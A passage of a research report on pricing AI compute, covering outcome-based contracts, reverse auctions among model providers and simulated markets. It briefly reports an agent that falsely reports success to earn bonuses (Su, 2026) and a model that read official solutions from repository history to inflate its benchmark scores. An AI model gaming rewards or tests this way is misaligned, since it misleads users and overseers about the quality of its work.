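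The cost of inspection can also use up the whole gain from a better model. In one of the researchers' examples, a better model costs $1 more to run and produces an answer worth $2, but the user can identify it only by paying $1 for an inspection, which leaves them with nothing. Inspecting at random would be cheaper, since the user could inspect less often and promise a larger payment when they do. At the limit, though, this means enormous payments that are almost never made, which the researchers reject as impractical.

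Some simple contracts also fail because users can stop whenever they like. Velasevic and colleagues consider a user who pays for each success but leaves after the first, perhaps because they needed only one proof or one working program. The provider then receives a single payment whichever model it runs, so it prefers the model that reaches a success at the lowest cost. On a set of 50 software problems, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.36 times as much. Sonnet would therefore reach its first success for a little over a third of what Opus would cost to do the same.

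That is a failure if the user needed the better model, but it doesn't necessarily reduce welfare. Provider 1 spends an average of $1.11 per right answer at the high level and 36 cents at the low level. If the user can recognize a wrong answer at once and ask again, the low level is the efficient choice. The argument for the better model depends on mistakes being harmful or hard to spot, as in the medical summaries.

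Paying only for an unbroken run of successes fails for a different reason. A user who leaves after the first failure pays nothing, so the provider has no reason to spend more on the better model.

Velasevic and colleagues propose a fixed payment at the end, which the provider receives if its record is at least as likely to have come from the better model as from the cheaper one. With Provider 1's accuracy rates, a wrong answer is such strong evidence against the better model that the provider needs five right answers to offset it. The payment must be large enough to make the better model more profitable under every stopping rule the user might follow. The provider can still lose money, because it gets nothing if the first answer is wrong and the user leaves, even if it used the better model. A more lenient rule can limit the chance of this to, say, 10%, but the user then has to offer a larger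 payment.

### Noisy scores, gaming and risk

Paying for results is more expensive when the evaluator is unreliable. Saig and colleagues showed in 2024 that a user can always compensate for noise by paying more, but the payment can exceed the value of the answers. Suppose the evaluator misjudges 10% of Provider 1's answers, right and wrong ones alike. The high level then passes 82% of the time and the low level 66%, and the expected payment needed to support the high level rises from $3.375 to $3.84 per query. If the evaluator misjudges 20%, the payment rises to about $4.63, more than the $4.50 the answers are worth.

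The provider may also learn to please the evaluator instead of the user. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, models an AI agent that earns a bonus for tasks it reports as successful. If nobody checks, the agent earns the most by always reporting success. In simulations of 3,000 tasks each, a scheme that included audits and performance reviews reduced the rate of gaming from 0.333 to 0.115. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) combines payment for outcomes with liability for defects, which would give a seller some reason to care about faults that appear after the user accepts the work.

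In Su's other experiment, with 240 runs of two language models, describing rewards in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. A contract that pays for results therefore has to give the incentive to whoever sets the compute level. But spending 4.8 times as much improves the return per dollar only if the original success rate was below about 21%, so paying enough to get the best possible result can also be wasteful.

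Payment for results moves risk from the user to the provider. Under the contract with five cents per point and a $3.25 fee, Provider 1 gains 75 cents on a query if the answer is right and loses $4.25 if it is wrong. Over thousands of queries these differences mostly average out, but an error in the expected accuracy does not. If the customer's questions turn out to be harder than expected and the high level gets only 80% right, Provider 1 loses 25 cents per query instead of earning 25 cents. A cautious provider would charge extra for that risk or refuse customers with unfamiliar tasks.

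### Who could get such a contract

Velasevic and colleagues assume that the customer is powerful enough, alone or with others, to propose the payment rule. That may be true of a hospital group, but not of a person with a $20 subscription. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few providers come to dominate the market, only large customers will be able to negotiate payment by results. If providers compete mainly on performance, payment for compute may remain the norm.

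They also consider a third possibility, that providers offer outcome-based prices themselves because customers like them. Provider 1 would have a reason to do this, since it loses 25 cents per query when it cannot prove its effort. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which simulates a labor market for AI agents, offers some support. Clients did better when pay depended on performance than when they paid flat fees, and this result held under several versions of the market's rules. The effect on how much the agents invested in training was less consistent.

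According to Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, Amazon's 2026 guidance to businesses recommends outcome-based pricing for AI agents. In its recruitment example, the customer would pay one amount for each candidate the agent screens successfully and another for each person hired. These outcomes are easier to measure than the quality of a summary, but they depend on more than the provider's effort. The number of people hired also depends on the salary, the labor market and the customer's own decision to hire.

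## The case for letting providers bid for each task

In the previous section, a user could get the right compute level by paying Provider 1 the full value of its answers and charging it a fixed fee. But most users can't know how large a fee Provider 1 would accept. Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction that lets competition set the fee. Providers bid for each task, and the winner receives the full value of its answers minus the value that the second-best bidder offered. The auction maximizes social welfare, but it can leave the user worse off than per-token prices do.

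### How the auction works

In a reverse auction, sellers compete for a job. Here, the user sends a small set of representative queries to a third-party platform. Each provider picks a compute level, estimates how good its answers would be, and bids a quality and a price. The platform gives the task to the provider that offers the highest value, which is quality minus price.

The user then pays

winner's quality − runner-up's value

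and so comes away with exactly the value that the runner-up offered. Because the payment depends on the second-best offer, this is a second-price auction, a type that the economist William Vickrey analyzed in 1961. The winner always receives more than the price it bid.

In the two-provider example, suppose both providers offer their low compute level at cost. Provider 1 bids quality worth $1.40 at a price of 25 cents, for a value of $1.15. Provider 2 bids quality worth $1.00 at a price of 50 cents, for a value of 50 cents. Provider 1 wins, and the user pays the quality of its bid minus the value of Provider 2's bid, or $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90. Provider 1 earns 65 cents and the user keeps 50 cents, so welfare is $1.15, up from 80 cents under per-token prices.

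Flat pricing gave almost the same result when Provider 2 sold at cost. But to set its flat price of 89 cents, Provider 1 had to know what Provider 2 could offer. In the auction, the platform calculates the price from the bids.

### Why providers bid their costs

A dominant strategy is one that does at least as well as any other, whatever the other players do. Each provider in this auction has a dominant strategy, which is to choose the compute level that maximizes welfare and bid the cost of running it (Theorem 5).

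To see why, take one provider and let V be the highest value that any rival offers. If the provider wins with answers of quality q that cost c to generate, it receives q − V and spends c, so its profit is

(q − V) − c = (q − c) − V

If it loses, it earns nothing. Its own price does not appear in the formula and affects only whether it wins.

At any given compute level, the provider does best by bidding a price equal to its cost. It profits from winning only if q − c is greater than V. A bid at cost offers the user a value of q − c, so such a bid wins in exactly those cases. Bidding a higher price never raises the payment and can lose a profitable task, while bidding a lower price can only win extra tasks that lose money.

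As with flat prices, the provider cannot change V, so it earns the most by choosing the compute level that maximizes welfare, q − c.

Against Provider 2's offer of 50 cents, Provider 1 would earn 65 cents at its low level and 30 cents at its high level. If it asked for 80 cents at the low level instead of 25, it would still win and earn 65 cents, but if it asked for 95 cents, it would lose. Provider 2 could not win with its low level even if it offered it for free. It could win by offering its high level for less than 75 cents, but it would then receive 75 cents for an answer that costs it $10.

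When every provider follows this strategy, the value of each bid equals the most welfare that provider can create, so the task goes to the provider that can create the most, and the price of anarchy is 1. In an earlier example, users chose an answer that created 57 cents of welfare over one that created 60 because the posted prices made it a better deal for them. The auction fixes this problem, which better compute levels cannot do. The 60-cent answer wins, and the user's value rises from 55 cents to 57.

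### Paying for measured quality

Theorem 5 assumes that providers report their quality honestly. If the platform believed them without checking, Provider 2 could claim that its low level was always right. Its bid would appear to be worth $1.50 and would beat Provider 1's. The user would pay $2.00 − $1.15 = $0.85 for an answer really worth $1.00, and Provider 2 would make 35 cents.

In an extended version of the auction, the platform scores a sample of the winner's answers and bases the payment on the measured quality instead of the claimed quality. An honest bid is then a dominant strategy, provided that the measurement is right on average (Theorem 6). The proof uses the same formula as before for the winner's average profit, (q − c) − V, but q is now the quality the winner actually delivers. A false claim can therefore change which provider wins but not the winner's average profit. Provider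 2 could still win by claiming perfect accuracy, but its average payment would be $1.00 − $1.15 = −$0.15, so it would owe 15 cents per query on top of the 50 cents it spent on the answer.

The platform does not need to see the compute level either. After winning, Provider 1 can run any level, but it still earns the most at the low one. The auction therefore deals with hidden effort as well as false claims. *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, by Cao, Wang and colleagues, applies the same branch of economics to providers that secretly substitute cheaper models or pad answers with meaningless tokens.

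If the platform scored every answer separately, Provider 1 would receive $1.50 for each right answer and pay 50 cents for each wrong one, for an average of 90 cents per answer. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) use the same form of payment in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* and suggest that providers put money into a reserve in advance to cover what they owe. As with other payment for results, the provider bears the risk of poor answers, so the user would still keep 50 cents on average if Provider 1 turned out to be right only 60% of the time.

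### Why an efficient auction can leave users worse off

Like flat prices, the auction recovers all the lost welfare in the two-provider example but leaves the user worse off, with 50 cents instead of 55. Provider 1 gains 40 cents. The next table shows how the auction would divide the gains in this market and in variations on the report's earlier examples.

| Market | User value, per token / auction | Winner's profit, per token / auction | Welfare, per token / auction |
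|---|---|---|---|
| Two providers, a point worth 2 cents | $0.55 / $0.50 | $0.25 / $0.65 | $0.80 / $1.15 |
| Two providers, a point worth 5 cents | $3.25 / $2.00 | $0.25 / $1.50 | $3.50 / $3.50 |
| Providers A, B and C | $0.65 / $0.64 | $0.10 / $0.16 | $0.75 / $0.80 |
| Market with too little compute | $0.75 / $0.76 | $0.05 / $0.06 | $0.80 / $0.82 |
| A and a copy that costs 1 cent more to run | $0.75 / $0.79 | $0.05 / $0.01 | $0.80 / $0.80 |

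When providers bid for each task, the runner-up bids at cost, which makes its offer worth more to the user. In the first market, Provider 2's offer rises from 37.5 cents to 50. But the winner now only has to match the runner-up's offer. Under per-token prices, Provider 1 gave the user 55 cents because none of its compute levels would have left the user with just over 37.5.

The user therefore gains only if the margin the runner-up gives up exceeds the extra value the leader used to provide. When A competes with a near-copy of itself, the user gains four cents and A loses the same amount. When a point is worth five cents, Provider 1 has a large lead over its rival, but its per-token price keeps it from charging as much as that lead would allow. The auction removes that limit and doubles the price from $1.25 to $2.50, with no gain in welfare. User value also fell in some of the simulations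 by Artola Velasco and colleagues.

Economists have studied this conflict in government purchasing, where the cheapest bid is often not the best. Some road-building contracts go to the firm with the best combination of price and speed. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) models auctions in which firms bid on price and quality and the buyer ranks the bids with a scoring rule. In a second-score auction, the winner can deliver any combination of price and quality that matches its closest rival's score. The auction for model answers follows this rule, with user value as the score.

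In 2008, the economists John Asker and Estelle Cantillon extended the theory to suppliers whose costs differ in several ways, for example when one firm is cheap at basic quality but expensive at high quality. They showed that a single number per supplier is enough to predict how it will bid. In the auction for model answers, that number is the most welfare a provider can create.

Che also found that the best scoring rule for the buyer gives quality less weight than the buyer does. In the two-provider example, suppose a point is worth two cents to the user, but the user announces a rule that counts it as one. Provider 1's low level then scores 70 − 25 = 45 cents, and Provider 2's scores 50 − 50 = 0. Provider 1 still wins, but the user pays 70 cents instead of 90 and keeps 70 cents of the value. The user does better than under the honest rule or per-token prices, and welfare is still $1.15.

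The same tactic can reduce welfare. If a point is worth five cents and the rule counts it as three, Provider 1 switches to its low level, because the high level no longer scores enough to justify its cost. Welfare falls from $3.50 to $3.25, but the user pays only $1.10 and keeps $2.40 instead of $2.00. A platform acting for users might therefore choose a less efficient auction. Asker and Cantillon (2010) compare simpler ways of buying separately with the most efficient mechanism and with the one that is best for the buyer.

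### Learning quality and cost along the way

A provider may not know how well its model will do on a new task or how many tokens it will need. Rontogiannis and colleagues designed a later auction in which the platform learns each provider's quality and the providers learn their own costs. A user with a long series of similar queries sets a minimum average score, such as 76% of answers correct, and the platform looks for the cheapest provider that meets it.

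Each provider keeps a standing bid for serving one query and can change it only after serving one. The platform works as follows:

1. It sends one query to each provider and pays the maximum price, which is an upper limit on what any query could cost to serve.
2. For each later query, it takes every provider's average score so far and adds a margin for error. It excludes providers that still fall below the user's minimum.
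3. If any remaining provider has served too few queries, the platform sends the query to one of these providers at random and pays the maximum price. The number required rises over time, but more slowly than the total number of queries.
4. Otherwise, it chooses the provider with the lowest bid after a discount, which is larger for providers it has tried less often.
5. The winner of such a round receives the highest bid with which it would still have won, up to the maximum price.

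After a provider has answered m queries, its margin for error is

√( log(2π²Nm²/(3δ)) / (2m) )

where N is the number of providers and δ is the chance of failure that the platform accepts. With nine providers and a δ of 5%, this is about 29 percentage points after 100 answers and 3.6 after 10,000. The discount in step 4 is the same margin multiplied by the maximum price.

Suppose the maximum price is 10 cents. One provider bids one cent and has an error margin of 2 points, while its only rival bids four cents and has an error margin of 10 points. After discounts of 0.2 cents and one cent, the bids count as 0.8 cents and 3 cents. The first provider wins and receives 3.2 cents, the most it could have bid and still won. As the platform collects more scores, both discounts shrink and the payment approaches the rival's bid of four cents.

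Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that a provider that always bids its average cost so far never expects to lose money. This strategy also gives the best worst-case profit to a provider that does not know its rivals' costs and quality or how many queries are left. This is because any query might be the last, and the winner's payment for it does not depend on its own bid. A provider that expected thousands more queries might do better with another strategy, so bidding average cost is not a dominant strategy.

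If all providers bid this way, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the cheapest qualified provider serves all but a shrinking fraction of the queries, and the average payment approaches the average cost of the second-cheapest qualified provider. Learning can be slow. The number of queries needed to rule out an unqualified provider grows roughly with the inverse square of its distance below the minimum, so a provider that misses by two points takes about four times as many queries to exclude as one that misses by four. Even with the best settings, the guaranteed limit on the payment's average error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of queries, so halving it takes about eight times as many queries.

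The researchers tested the platform with simulated providers that served small Llama and Qwen models. Each run had 70,000 queries, and the results are averages over 30 runs. The table shows results from the end of the runs, and its payment figures exclude queries for which the platform paid the maximum price.

| | GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 9 | 4 |
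| Providers that met the minimum | 3 | 2 |
| Cheapest qualified provider | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Its share of queries | 96% | 97% |
| Payment compared with its cost | 71% higher | 10% higher |
| Payment compared with its list price | 37% higher | 12% lower |

The cheapest qualified provider became the most frequently chosen after about 10,000 queries on GSM8K and 30,000 on GPQA. That was much sooner than the theory guarantees, but too late to help a customer with a few hundred queries. GPQA took longer because the platform needed about 11,000 queries to exclude an unqualified model that was only 3.7 percentage points below the minimum.

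Rontogiannis and colleagues see the spread in the auction's margins, from 10% to 71%, as a sign that the fixed-price market is substantially inefficient. The spread is better evidence about prices than about welfare, since a high margin only moves money from users to providers. On GSM8K, a user would have done better buying from the same provider at its list price. That comparison depends on the researchers' assumption that list prices are 25% above cost. If list prices were 50% above cost for every provider, the auction's margins would stay about the same, but its payments would be about 14% above the list price on GSM8K and 27% below it on GPQA.

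### What a quality threshold leaves out

This platform does not weigh quality against cost. A provider gains nothing from exceeding the user's minimum quality, and the platform eventually excludes a provider that falls just short, however cheap it is. Asker and Cantillon showed in 2008 that, in their model, scoring auctions do better than price-only auctions with a minimum quality.

The model of Rontogiannis and colleagues fixes each provider's quality and cost on a task. If providers could also choose their compute levels, they would have a reason to use the cheapest one that meets the minimum. The next table applies this to the two-provider example, assuming that a point is worth two cents and that the platform has handled enough queries to learn each provider's quality.

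| Minimum accuracy | Provider 1's level | Price | User value | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | low | $0.50 | $0.90 | $1.15 |
| 60% | low | $10.00 | −$8.60 | $1.15 |
| 80% | high | $10.00 | −$8.20 | $0.80 |

With a minimum accuracy of 45%, the user does far better than in the scoring auction because they don't pay extra for Provider 1's higher accuracy. With a minimum of 60%, Provider 2 qualifies only at its high level, which costs $10. That $10 sets the price of an answer that costs Provider 1 25 cents, and a sensible user would refuse to pay it. With a minimum of 80%, Provider 1 has to use its wasteful high level.

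A low minimum can also lead to too little compute. If a point is worth five cents, Provider 1's high compute level is best for welfare, but with a minimum of 45%, the provider has no reason to go beyond its low level. To set the right minimum, the user would have to know what quality is worth buying, which depends on costs that the auction is supposed to reveal.

### Collusion, false bids and too few bidders

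Second-price auctions are vulnerable to collusion, as both groups of researchers acknowledge. In the two-provider example, suppose Provider 2 agrees to stay out of the scoring auction. The user's only alternative is then to buy nothing, which is worth zero, so the user pays the full $1.40. Provider 1 earns 50 cents more than before and can share the gain with Provider 2, which would have earned nothing by bidding honestly. Provider 2 has little reason to break the agreement because it cannot win the task at a profit.

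This agreement does not reduce welfare, since Provider 1 still uses its low level of compute, but the user loses their whole share of the gains. The same thing happens without an agreement if only one provider is good enough to bid. Rontogiannis and colleagues assume that at least two providers qualify. If the platform believes that only one does, that provider receives the maximum price.

A user can limit the damage by refusing any offer worth less than a set minimum. If the user in the example insists on at least 40 cents, Provider 1 can charge no more than $1.00 even when it is the only bidder. But if the user insists on more than $1.15, Provider 1 cannot make a profit and the task goes unserved.

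False bids can also hurt the winner. The platform measures only the winner's quality, so nobody checks the runner-up's claims. Provider 2 could claim 80% accuracy at a price of 50 cents, a value of $1.10. It would still lose, but Provider 1's profit would drop from 65 cents to 5 cents. Provider 2 would earn nothing and would risk winning the task at a loss, but it might do this to weaken a competitor. A platform that wanted to please its users could also submit a false bid to reduce the winner's profit. Providers would therefore need some way to check that the bids are real.

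### Tasks without a reliable score

Theorem 6 requires scores that are right on average. Automatic tests can often provide these for programming and mathematics, but open-ended writing is harder to score. Scoring errors can change the compute level even if they don't favor any provider. Suppose a percentage point of accuracy is worth five cents and the platform misjudges 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Provider 1's measured accuracy is then 62% at the low level and 74% at the high one. The 12-point difference earns it 60 cents, less than the 75 cents of extra cost, so it chooses the low level, which loses 25 cents of welfare per query. A platform that knew its error rate could correct for this.

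Chen and colleagues allow for two kinds of error. The platform can misjudge an answer, and providers can misjudge what the platform will accept. In their auction, each provider bids according to its own estimate of the chance that its answer will pass. The welfare loss per query is then at most

2 × v × L × (platform's error + largest provider's error)

where v is the value of a successful answer. L is the most that the chance of success can change when the gap between a model's ability and the task's difficulty changes by one unit, and the errors are typical sizes in the same units. With a standard S-shaped curve, L is a quarter. If a right answer is worth $2.00 and both errors are 0.1, the auction loses at most 20 cents per query. The limit falls to zero as the errors do.

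They also tested the auction on recorded answers from 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Small prediction programs stood in for the providers and estimated the chance that each model would answer correctly. On all six benchmarks, the auction achieved higher average quality over a range of costs than routers that predict every model's performance centrally. The lead was tiny on some benchmarks, such as a common-sense test where the auction scored 0.8968 and the best central router 0.8965. On a programming test, the auction scored 0.805 and the best central router 0.775. The auction's score rose to 0.821 when the simulated providers could also use results from similar past questions. These results support the idea that providers' private knowledge can improve the match between queries and models. But the programs bid as the theory recommends, so the experiment could not show whether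 real companies would do the same.

### The cost of bidding

Running an auction for every query need not take much computing. Chen and colleagues found that the platform's own processing time stayed nearly constant as the number of models rose from 3 to 11. The extra data sent between the platform and the providers grew roughly in proportion to the number of models, but would be the main source of delay only on connections slower than about 0.4 megabytes per second.

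Working out what to bid can cost far more. Suppose both providers in the two-provider example test 100 sample queries at each compute level. That costs Provider 1 $125 and Provider 2 $1,050. The auction adds 35 cents of welfare per query, so the task would need nearly 3,400 queries to cover the cost of the tests. Provider 2 does not win the task, so it would lose its $1,050 and might not bid next time.

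Providers can save money by using past data or standard benchmarks that resemble the task. The design by Rontogiannis and colleagues avoids separate tests by learning from real queries, but the user pays the maximum price for many of the early ones. The researchers suggest that providers could share this cost, because the eventual winner also benefits from the learning.

### Who would join

Users and providers often disagree about whether the auction is better than per-token pricing. A provider far ahead of its rivals can charge more in the auction, but its customers would prefer per-token prices. When rivals are close, users gain from the auction, but the winner's profit can almost disappear. In the market with too little compute, both sides gain because the auction adds two cents of welfare per query, split equally between them.

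Artola Velasco and colleagues expect users to join first, especially those who find it hard to compare providers. Providers might then accept lower profits per query to reach more customers. This is plausible for a small provider that is good at a particular task but has trouble attracting customers. Well-known providers that already have customers have less reason to join, and without such providers there may be too few good bids to keep prices down.

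The live platforms that these researchers discuss do not run either auction. Chen and colleagues write that commercial routers such as OpenRouter and Requesty, which direct queries to different models, largely predict performance themselves. Rontogiannis and colleagues also mention The Grid and Artificial Analysis, and note that some platforms rank providers partly by price, while others get providers to compete on their rates. But providers on these platforms still typically charge a fixed price per token, so they earn more from a longer answer. Both Artola Velasco and colleagues and Rontogiannis and colleagues list a trial with real providers as future work.

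## How large the loss is in simulated markets

There is no estimate of the price of anarchy in the real market, because nobody outside the companies knows what an answer costs to generate and nobody knows what most users think it is worth. Artola Velasco and colleagues instead simulated a market. They measured the accuracy and length of real models' answers, took prices from public listings and assumed the rest. The largest loss they report is for school mathematics, where the price of anarchy is 1.19, though most of that loss disappears if users choose carefully.

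### How the simulated market works

The researchers simulated two markets, treating each of twelve small open models as a separate provider. One market has nine ordinary models, four from the Llama family and five from Qwen, each with at most eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The other has three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, meaning that DeepSeek trained smaller Llama and Qwen models to imitate R1.

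The providers compete to answer questions from GSM8K, GPQA, AIME or TruthfulQA. The first three contain mathematics and science questions with known answers. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and an answer's score depends on whether it is closer in meaning to a true reference answer or a false one.

Ordinary models used majority voting or best-of-n with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 attempts per question. The reasoning models had no effort setting, so the researchers generated 32 answers to each question and sorted them by the number of reasoning tokens. The shortest fifth represented the lowest compute level and the longest fifth the highest.

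Prices come from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models and lists companies that run them. Prices for the ordinary models range from 6.5 to 20 cents per million output tokens. The researchers assumed every price was 25% above cost.

The simulations also required a dollar value for accuracy. The paper gives $0.008 per percentage point for GSM8K, which would make an answer from a model with 93% accuracy worth 74 cents. But in the results, user value and price add up to only about 0.74 cents, which fits a value of $0.008 per right answer. On that reading, a right answer is worth two cents on GPQA and five cents on AIME.

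Running the best GSM8K model 64 times costs less than half a cent. If its answer were worth 74 cents, even the most wasteful compute level would cost less than 1% of that value, so the 19% loss could not arise.

User rationality, β, is 1,000 in the main results. This value is based on experiments with simple games, where players' β was between 4 and 16 for payoffs from zero to one. A typical user value in the simulation is $0.005, and dividing the experimental range by that gives 800 to 3,200. For the reasoning models on AIME, where user value is nearly $0.05, the same calculation would give only about 80 to 330.

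All providers start at their lowest compute level. At each step, the simulation randomly picks a provider that could earn more by changing its level and moves it one level towards its most profitable choice. This repeats until no provider can earn more by changing. On GSM8K, the market with three reasoning models settled after 12 steps.

### The result for school mathematics

The next table compares per-token prices with the researchers' auction on GSM8K. The ordinary models use best-of-n. Amounts are in dollars per 1,000 queries.

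| Market | Compute level | Social welfare | User value | Provider profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, per token | 16 attempts | 5.8 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary models, auction | 2 attempts | 7.3 | 7.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Reasoning models, per token | level 4 of 5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning models, auction | level 4 of 5 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The price of anarchy is the welfare at the best compute levels divided by the welfare at equilibrium, with users still making mistakes when they choose providers. It is 1.19 for the ordinary models and about 1.006 for the reasoning models. The auction raises welfare by more than these ratios imply, about 26% and 4%, because it also changes which providers answer the queries. For the ordinary models, the best compute levels would raise welfare from $5.80 to about $6.90, with some users still choosing weak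 providers. The auction raises it to $7.30 by sending every query to the best provider, Qwen2.5-7B.

Artola Velasco and colleagues also split the gain in the opposite order. If Qwen2.5-7B served everyone at its equilibrium level of 16 attempts, welfare would be $6.43. Cutting the attempts to two would then raise it to $7.36. Depending on the order, better compute levels account for roughly 60% to 70% of the auction's gain, and a better choice of provider for the rest.

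The 14 attempts that the auction eliminates cost a little under a dollar per 1,000 queries, and removing them raises welfare by 93 cents, so they add almost nothing to accuracy. This is the kind of waste described in the two-provider example, but with nine providers competing.

The loss also occurs when some percentage points of accuracy are worth more to users than others. When the researchers assumed that a model with less than 70% accuracy was worth nothing, the price of anarchy was 1.18.

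### How much depends on careful users

The researchers ran ten combinations of benchmark and method at three levels of user rationality. The table gives social welfare in dollars per 1,000 queries.

| Benchmark and method | β = 200 | β = 1,000 | β = 100,000 | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, majority voting | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| GSM8K, best-of-n | 4.7 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
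| AIME, majority voting | 4.85 | 7.66 | 8.56 | 9.26 |
| AIME, best-of-n | 4.57 | 6.90 | 8.49 | 8.58 |
| AIME, chain of thought | 47.70 | 48.92 | 49.06 | 49.76 |
| GPQA, majority voting | 4.99 | 6.37 | 7.18 | 7.23 |
| GPQA, best-of-n | 4.62 | 6.17 | 7.01 | 7.08 |
| GPQA, chain of thought | 14.00 | 15.50 | 15.42 | 15.97 |
| TruthfulQA, best-of-n | 1.22 | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.62 |

On GSM8K with best-of-n, per-token pricing produces $1.50 less welfare than the auction when β is 1,000, but only about 10 cents less when β is 100,000. As β rises, users choose more carefully, which leads them to better providers and pushes providers to use less compute. The number of attempts at equilibrium falls from 32 to 16 to 4.

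The size of the loss depends on which β is realistic. When β is 1,000 and two providers' offers differ by $1 per 1,000 queries, users choose the worse one 27% of the time. That is plausible for someone asking a few questions, who loses a tenth of a cent on each, but less plausible for a company choosing a provider for a million queries, which would lose $1,000. However, a β of 100,000 is about 30 times the top of the range that the researchers took from experiments, and nobody has estimated β from the choices of real API customers.

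Careful users do not always prevent waste. On AIME with majority voting, Llama-3.2-3B is so far ahead of its rivals that its provider can run 32 attempts per query and keep its customers, as Theorem 2 predicts. Eight attempts would be best for welfare. The figures imply that the extra 24 raise accuracy from about 19.5% to 21%, which is worth 74 cents per 1,000 queries but costs $1.44. Even with very careful users (β = 100,000), the auction produces 8% more welfare here than per-token pricing.

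The auction's percentage advantage also depends on how much answers are worth. The next table shows this for GSM8K with best-of-n and β = 1,000.

| Value of a right answer | Welfare per 1,000 queries, per token | Welfare per 1,000 queries, auction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 cents | $2.25 | $3.63 | 1.61 |
| 0.8 cents | $5.8 | $7.3 | 1.26 |
| 1.6 cents | $13.41 | $14.86 | 1.11 |

The gap is between $1.38 and $1.50 in all three rows, so a 19% loss on answers worth less than a cent is no reason to expect a 19% loss on answers worth several dollars.

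### Who gains from the auction

When β is 1,000, users do better in the auction in eight of the ten markets. When β is 100,000, they do worse in six, because users this careful already get most of what the auction could offer, and the winner can charge for its lead over the runner-up.

The largest loss to users is on AIME with chain of thought. With β at 100,000, user value falls from $48.99 per 1,000 queries under per-token prices to $45.84 in the auction, while the provider's profit rises from 7 cents to $3.92. Welfare increases by 70 cents, so most of the extra profit is value that users lose.

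### Why the reasoning results are weak evidence

The reasoning models seem to waste little compute, but the experiment left them little room to waste more because the researchers discarded any answer longer than 2,048 tokens. At the highest price among the three models, an answer of that length cost a user about 36 cents per 1,000 queries, less than 5% of what 1,000 right answers on GSM8K are worth. The ordinary models could cost more than $5 for the same number of queries by making 64 attempts at each. The price of anarchy of 1.006 is therefore weak evidence about current reasoning models, which can use tens of thousands of tokens on one question.

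The limit also removed most of the hard cases. After also dropping answers with fewer than five reasoning tokens, the researchers kept 58.5% of the outputs on GSM8K, 11.1% on GPQA and 3.1% on AIME. They warn that this may make the measured accuracy too high. On AIME, the auction's user value and price total exactly $50 per 1,000 queries, so the winning model must have answered every remaining question correctly. Gundogan and colleagues estimated that another of the three models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, would solve only about 30% of AIME problems even with unlimited reasoning.

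Sorting finished answers by length is also different from asking a model to think for longer. A model may write more because an attempt is going badly, which would make long reasoning look less useful than it is. On AIME, 100% of the shortest answers were right, compared with about 99% of the leading model's answers at the fourth level.

The results for ordinary models avoid these problems because the researchers controlled the number of attempts. But those models are small and old, and GPT-6.2 Astra's output tokens cost at least 200 times as much as theirs. The generation costs assumed for these models are also guesses. At given prices, the same compute level earns the most whatever the size of the margin, but the margin affects how much money is wasted. If cost were half the list price instead of four-fifths, the 14 unnecessary attempts on GSM8K would waste about 60 cents per 1,000 queries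 instead of 93.

Differences in margins between providers could also change which provider is best for welfare. In the later auction study by Rontogiannis and colleagues, margins varied widely between tasks. The group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems has published the sampled answers with their token counts, correctness labels and best-of-n scores, so other researchers can test different assumptions without running the models again.

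### What more effort buys in newer models

Tests of models released in 2026 give a better idea of how quickly the returns to reasoning shrink. Sun and colleagues measured the accuracy of eight models at several effort levels. The table shows the accuracy of three of them at low effort, high effort and the highest setting tested. That setting was xhigh for the two OpenAI models and max for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

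| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 76% / 95% / 97% | 97% / 99.7% / 99.7% | 66% / 89% / 91% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82% / 89% / 90% | 91% / 92% / 93% | 84% / 92% / 94% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 49% / 63% / 71% | 76% / 85% / 82% | 78% / 81% / 73% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected (programming) | 48% / 52% / 57% | 59% / 61% / 59% | 55% / 52% / 71% |

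Most of the gain on the first two benchmarks comes from settings below the highest. GPT-5.6-luna, the smaller OpenAI model, gains much more from effort than GPT-5.6-sol, which already scores close to the maximum on mathematics at low effort. The programming and command-line results are less certain, because the researchers ran each task once per setting and used only 44 programming problems. Kimi K3's rise from 52% to 71% is one of the clearest signs that the highest setting can be worth using, but even this is a difference of eight problems.

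"Corrected" refers to a flaw in the original programming benchmark, whose files included the project's history, where a model could find the official solution. GPT-5.6-sol looked at that solution in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh, which accounted for some of the apparent benefit of reasoning. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at xhigh fell from 77% to 59%, the same as at low effort.

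Cost rises more steadily than accuracy. On Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the xhigh setting cost 2.5 times as much as the low setting. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer programming tasks, xhigh cost 4.2 times as much as low. The largest increase in the study, from a model's cheapest setting to its most expensive, was 42-fold.

*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compares effort levels for three slightly older models, mostly using data from Artificial Analysis. It divides each change in accuracy by the growth in tokens to get an efficiency score. The last column is calculated from that score.

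| Model and benchmark | Change in effort | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond | high to xhigh | +0.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | high to xhigh | +1.3 | 1.7 |
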